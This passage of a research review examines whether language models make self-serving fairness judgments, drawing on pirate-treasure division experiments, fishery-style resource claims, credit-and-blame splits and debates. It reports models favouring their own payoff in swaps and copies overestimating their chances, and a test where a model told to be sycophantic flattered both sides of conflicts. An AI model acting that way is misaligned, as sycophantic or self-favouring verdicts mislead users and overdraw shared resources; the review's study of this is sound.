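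The models also changed their answers for trivial reasons. As an outsider, Claude gave its most common answer to Problem 1 in 77 per cent of attempts. That figure fell by 73 percentage points when Hosseini and Khanna listed the same people in a different order, although Claude still had no stake. In Problem 2, the versions with a role also changed this order, which may explain some of the role's apparent effects. The models also made arithmetic errors in their explanations. I would not infer selfishness or generosity from the table.

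According to Hosseini and Khanna, Herreiner and Puppe found no significant difference when their human respondents were among the recipients. People did show the bias in the strike and fishery experiments, so Herreiner and Puppe's problems may be poor at eliciting it. The recipients in these problems differ in what they like, but none can point to a larger past catch or a greater need, so a self-serving respondent has few arguments for a larger share.

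### People and models in the same position

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared people and models more closely. They started with the answers of 150 people who had each judged ten divisions of a pirates' treasure. For each model they ran 150 sessions, matched each session to one person, and asked the same ten questions in the same order. The model could see its earlier answers. This produced about 1,500 answers from each of the seven models in the main comparison.

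In one question, the respondent is one of four pirates sharing ten items, which it values at $241 in total. It receives a jacket and a rum barrel, which it values at $58, and it values the other pirates' bundles at $17, $73 and $93. Some versions of the question ask whether the share is acceptable, and others ask whether the respondent wants to keep it or swap with another pirate.

The pirate's bundle is not proportional, because it is worth less than $60.25, a quarter of the treasure. It is also not envy-free, because the pirate values two of the other bundles more. It does meet weaker standards, because adding any one of several items would bring it above a quarter, and the pirate would stop envying each richer pirate if that pirate lost one item. For example, the $93 bundle would be worth $53 without its diamond.

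The table shows how often respondents accepted bundles that met each standard, counting a refusal to swap as acceptance. The bundles in the last three rows met only the weaker standard.

| Standard that the bundle meets | People | DeepSeek-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 82% | 94% | 100% |
| At least a quarter of the total value | 66% | 58% | 53% | 47% |
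| A quarter after adding one item | 48% | 42% | 12% | 1% |
| At least the worst pile in the pirate's own best four-way split | 46% | 42% | 10% | 1% |
| Envy-free after removing one item from a richer bundle | 39% | 34% | 12% | 4% |

People and models ranked the standards similarly, but most models distinguished between them much more sharply. DeepSeek-70B was an exception and answered much as people did. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the comparison, accepted every envy-free bundle and almost none worth less than a quarter.

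A standard can be strict without being egocentric. If four fleets each insist on a quarter of the safe catch, their claims add up to exactly the safe catch. Many of the people in this experiment accepted less than a quarter, so the models' standard was stricter, but it did not exceed an equal share.

When they could see only their own bundle, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro generally did not accept even bundles worth at least a quarter, so their threshold for a fair share may have been higher than that. If four agents applied such a threshold to a fish stock, their claims would add up to more than the stock. But the models answered only yes or no and did not name an amount they would have accepted. Han and colleagues also did not ask whether the same bundle would be fair for a different pirate, so their results cannot distinguish a model with high standards for everyone from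 one with high standards only for itself.

The swaps show how far respondents pursued their own interest. When a swap would benefit only the respondent, people made it 72 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra and 35 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. When a swap would help the other pirate but hurt the respondent, people made it 17 per cent of the time, while six of the seven models never did. A pirate can take a better bundle without believing it deserves one, so these choices are not evidence of biased fairness judgments. For the same reason, neither are the labels that SovSim's readers gave to agents' reasons.

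Han and colleagues also had another language model read the written reasoning of three models and label the standard behind each answer. When the models saw only their own bundle and had to say whether it was acceptable, they usually checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they saw every bundle and could swap, they considered only their own payoff in 65 to 97 per cent of their explanations, except where the division was envy-free. A second language model agreed with most of the labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.70).

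Choosing a harvest is more like choosing a swap than judging whether a share is acceptable. An agent might therefore call an equal share fair when asked, but choose its harvest based only on its own earnings. Abels and colleagues found a similar difference between how models answered questions about dividing money and how they played.

The form of the question also affected the answers of the models Hosseini and Khanna tested. In Problem 2, GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts, but selected it more than 80 per cent of the time when choosing from a list that included it.

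### A strict rule that suits the role

A model that applies its rules strictly can still favour itself when it chooses a rule. Suppose separate copies of a model advise the four fleets in the earlier example, and each copy applies the rule that suits its fleet best. Each copy does the arithmetic correctly and gives the same answer every time, but the four claims add up to 133 per cent of the limit.

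Each copy follows a respectable principle, so the bias would not show up in any one copy's reasoning. It would appear only if someone moved a copy from Fleet A to Fleet D and saw its principle change. Messick and Sentis thought that people choose among interpretations of "equal" in a similar way.

Han and colleagues showed that models switch fairness standards in response to the question, not to a change in their own interest. The pirates in their experiment had no history, needs or merits to appeal to, so the experiment could not test whether a model picks the claim that favours its role.

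Models that are sensitive to wording could also make incompatible claims without favouring themselves. In the pirate experiment, acceptance fell when the question referred to the whole "allocation" instead of the respondent's "share". If one fleet's agent judges its own share and another fleet's agent judges the whole allocation, they may disagree only because they answered different questions.

### Adding up the claims

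No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given models unequal claims on one resource and asked each model what division would be fair. Language models therefore have no group egocentrism index to compare with the 1.23 from the 1996 fishery experiment. A few studies collect other kinds of claims that could conflict.

In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), agents that have earned a reward together each estimate their own contribution and use the estimate to argue for a share. The method tells them to use the Shapley value, the average amount a party adds to the total over every order in which the parties could have joined. If their claims added up to more than 100 per cent, the agents might have miscalculated rather than favoured themselves.

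In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents play a foraging game in which larger rewards came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. The midpoint of the two agents' choices determined the outcome for both. Each agent then divided the credit for a reward, or the blame for an attack, between itself and its partner on a scale from 0 to 1.

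The agents favoured themselves, though less than people did. On average, they took 0.031 more of the credit than of the blame, compared with 0.081 for people playing the same game.

The gap between credit and blame doesn't show whether the partners together claimed more than 100 per cent of the credit. The gap is 0.03 if each partner takes 0.53 of the credit and 0.50 of the blame, and also if each takes 0.50 of the credit and 0.47 of the blame. Their claims to credit add up to 106 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

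The agents' judgments also had little connection with how they played. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcomes tended to show less bias (a correlation of −0.25). Among the agents, the correlation was −0.04 and not significant once Okada and colleagues allowed for how far apart the partners' choices were.

Language models make their clearest incompatible claims in debates, though these claims are about who will win rather than what is fair. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had copies of the same model argue opposite sides of a policy question. After each speech, each copy privately estimated its chance of winning. The average across ten models was 64 per cent after the opening speeches and 75 per cent at the end, so the two sides' chances added up to 128 per cent at first and 150 per cent by the end.

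When Prasad and Nguyen told the copies that their chance was exactly 50 per cent, the total of their estimates started at 100 per cent and rose to 114. In the 1996 fishery, by contrast, discussion brought people's claims closer together. The difference may arise because a debate rewards opposition more than a conference does. The models may also be overconfident about anything they do, rather than persuaded that their side is right.

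### When copies agree

Four copies of a model are more likely than four human skippers to produce the same fairness rule first, because the copies have had the same training, while skippers bring different experiences to a dispute. Given the same prompt, the copies' answers differ only through randomness in how the model generates them.

The pirate experiment gives a rough idea of how much more alike a model's answers are than people's. People accepted 48 per cent of the bundles that would be worth a quarter of the total only after adding an item, so two randomly chosen human answers would agree about half the time. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted less than 1 per cent, so two of its answers would agree about 99 per cent of the time. Okada and colleagues likewise found that their agents' attitudes to risk varied only a little over half as much as people's, until they gave the agents different personalities.

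This could make it easier for copies to share a resource. If four copies all choose the same rule, their claims will always be compatible. But the copies would also share any mistake about the safe limit, and if they overestimated it, they would all agree on shares of a total that is too high.

Agreement between copies in equal positions is a poor guide to what they would do in unequal ones. The debates show that copies can give conflicting estimates when they are on opposite sides. If a model's role did change which fairness rule it chose, the similarity between copies could worsen overuse. Among people, one person's modest claim may offset another's large one, but copies would tend to favour their own roles to the same degree in every group.

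Copies of a model don't always agree even when they judge as outsiders. GPT-4o's most frequent answer to Problem 1 made up only 29 per cent of its answers, at a setting that allows a lot of variation. But this variation is unrelated to anyone's position, as was the fleets' random choice of rules in the earlier example.

### Judgment or advocacy

A model given the prompt "You represent the inshore fleet" may treat it as an instruction to argue for that fleet. It might then propose that the fleet get half the catch, although it would recommend a smaller share if asked for neutral advice. Similarly, a lawyer can demand the largest plausible sum for a client without misjudging what is fair.

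The students in the 1996 fishery were playing roles too, but each could have a personal opinion that differed from the fleet's official position. It is less clear what would count as a model's own opinion. Asking it privately means giving it another prompt, and if that prompt still includes the role, the model may keep playing it.

Instructions alone can make a model give incompatible verdicts. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a test with 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side. A model told to be strongly sycophantic, meaning to flatter and agree with the user, cleared both sides in 998 conflicts, or 63 per cent. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that siding with both users requires inconsistent moral judgments. The verdicts conflict much as two fleets' claims do, but the model had nothing to gain from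 either side.

In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the models' opening estimates averaged 64.1 per cent when they were private and 63.5 per cent when the opponent could see them. The models therefore don't seem to have exaggerated to bluff their opponents, but they may have written the private estimates in the character of a confident debater.

Instructions about character do not always change what a model judges to be fair. Han and colleagues told some models that they were selfish and others that they were generous. Neither instruction consistently raised or lowered the share of bundles the models accepted.

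An agent that acts on an inflated claim does the same harm to the stock whether it is advocating for its fleet or is biased, but the remedies differ. Instructions to find a division that is fair to everyone should make an advocate drop the claim, whereas a biased judge would keep favouring its own fleet even while trying to be impartial.

Comparing a model's answers in different roles could still mislead if the wording changes with the role. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports that models from six families were significantly less likely to classify sentences containing "you" as fair. A model might therefore object to "you get 250 tonnes" more often than to "Fleet D gets 250 tonnes" because of the pronoun, even if it doesn't favour Fleet D.
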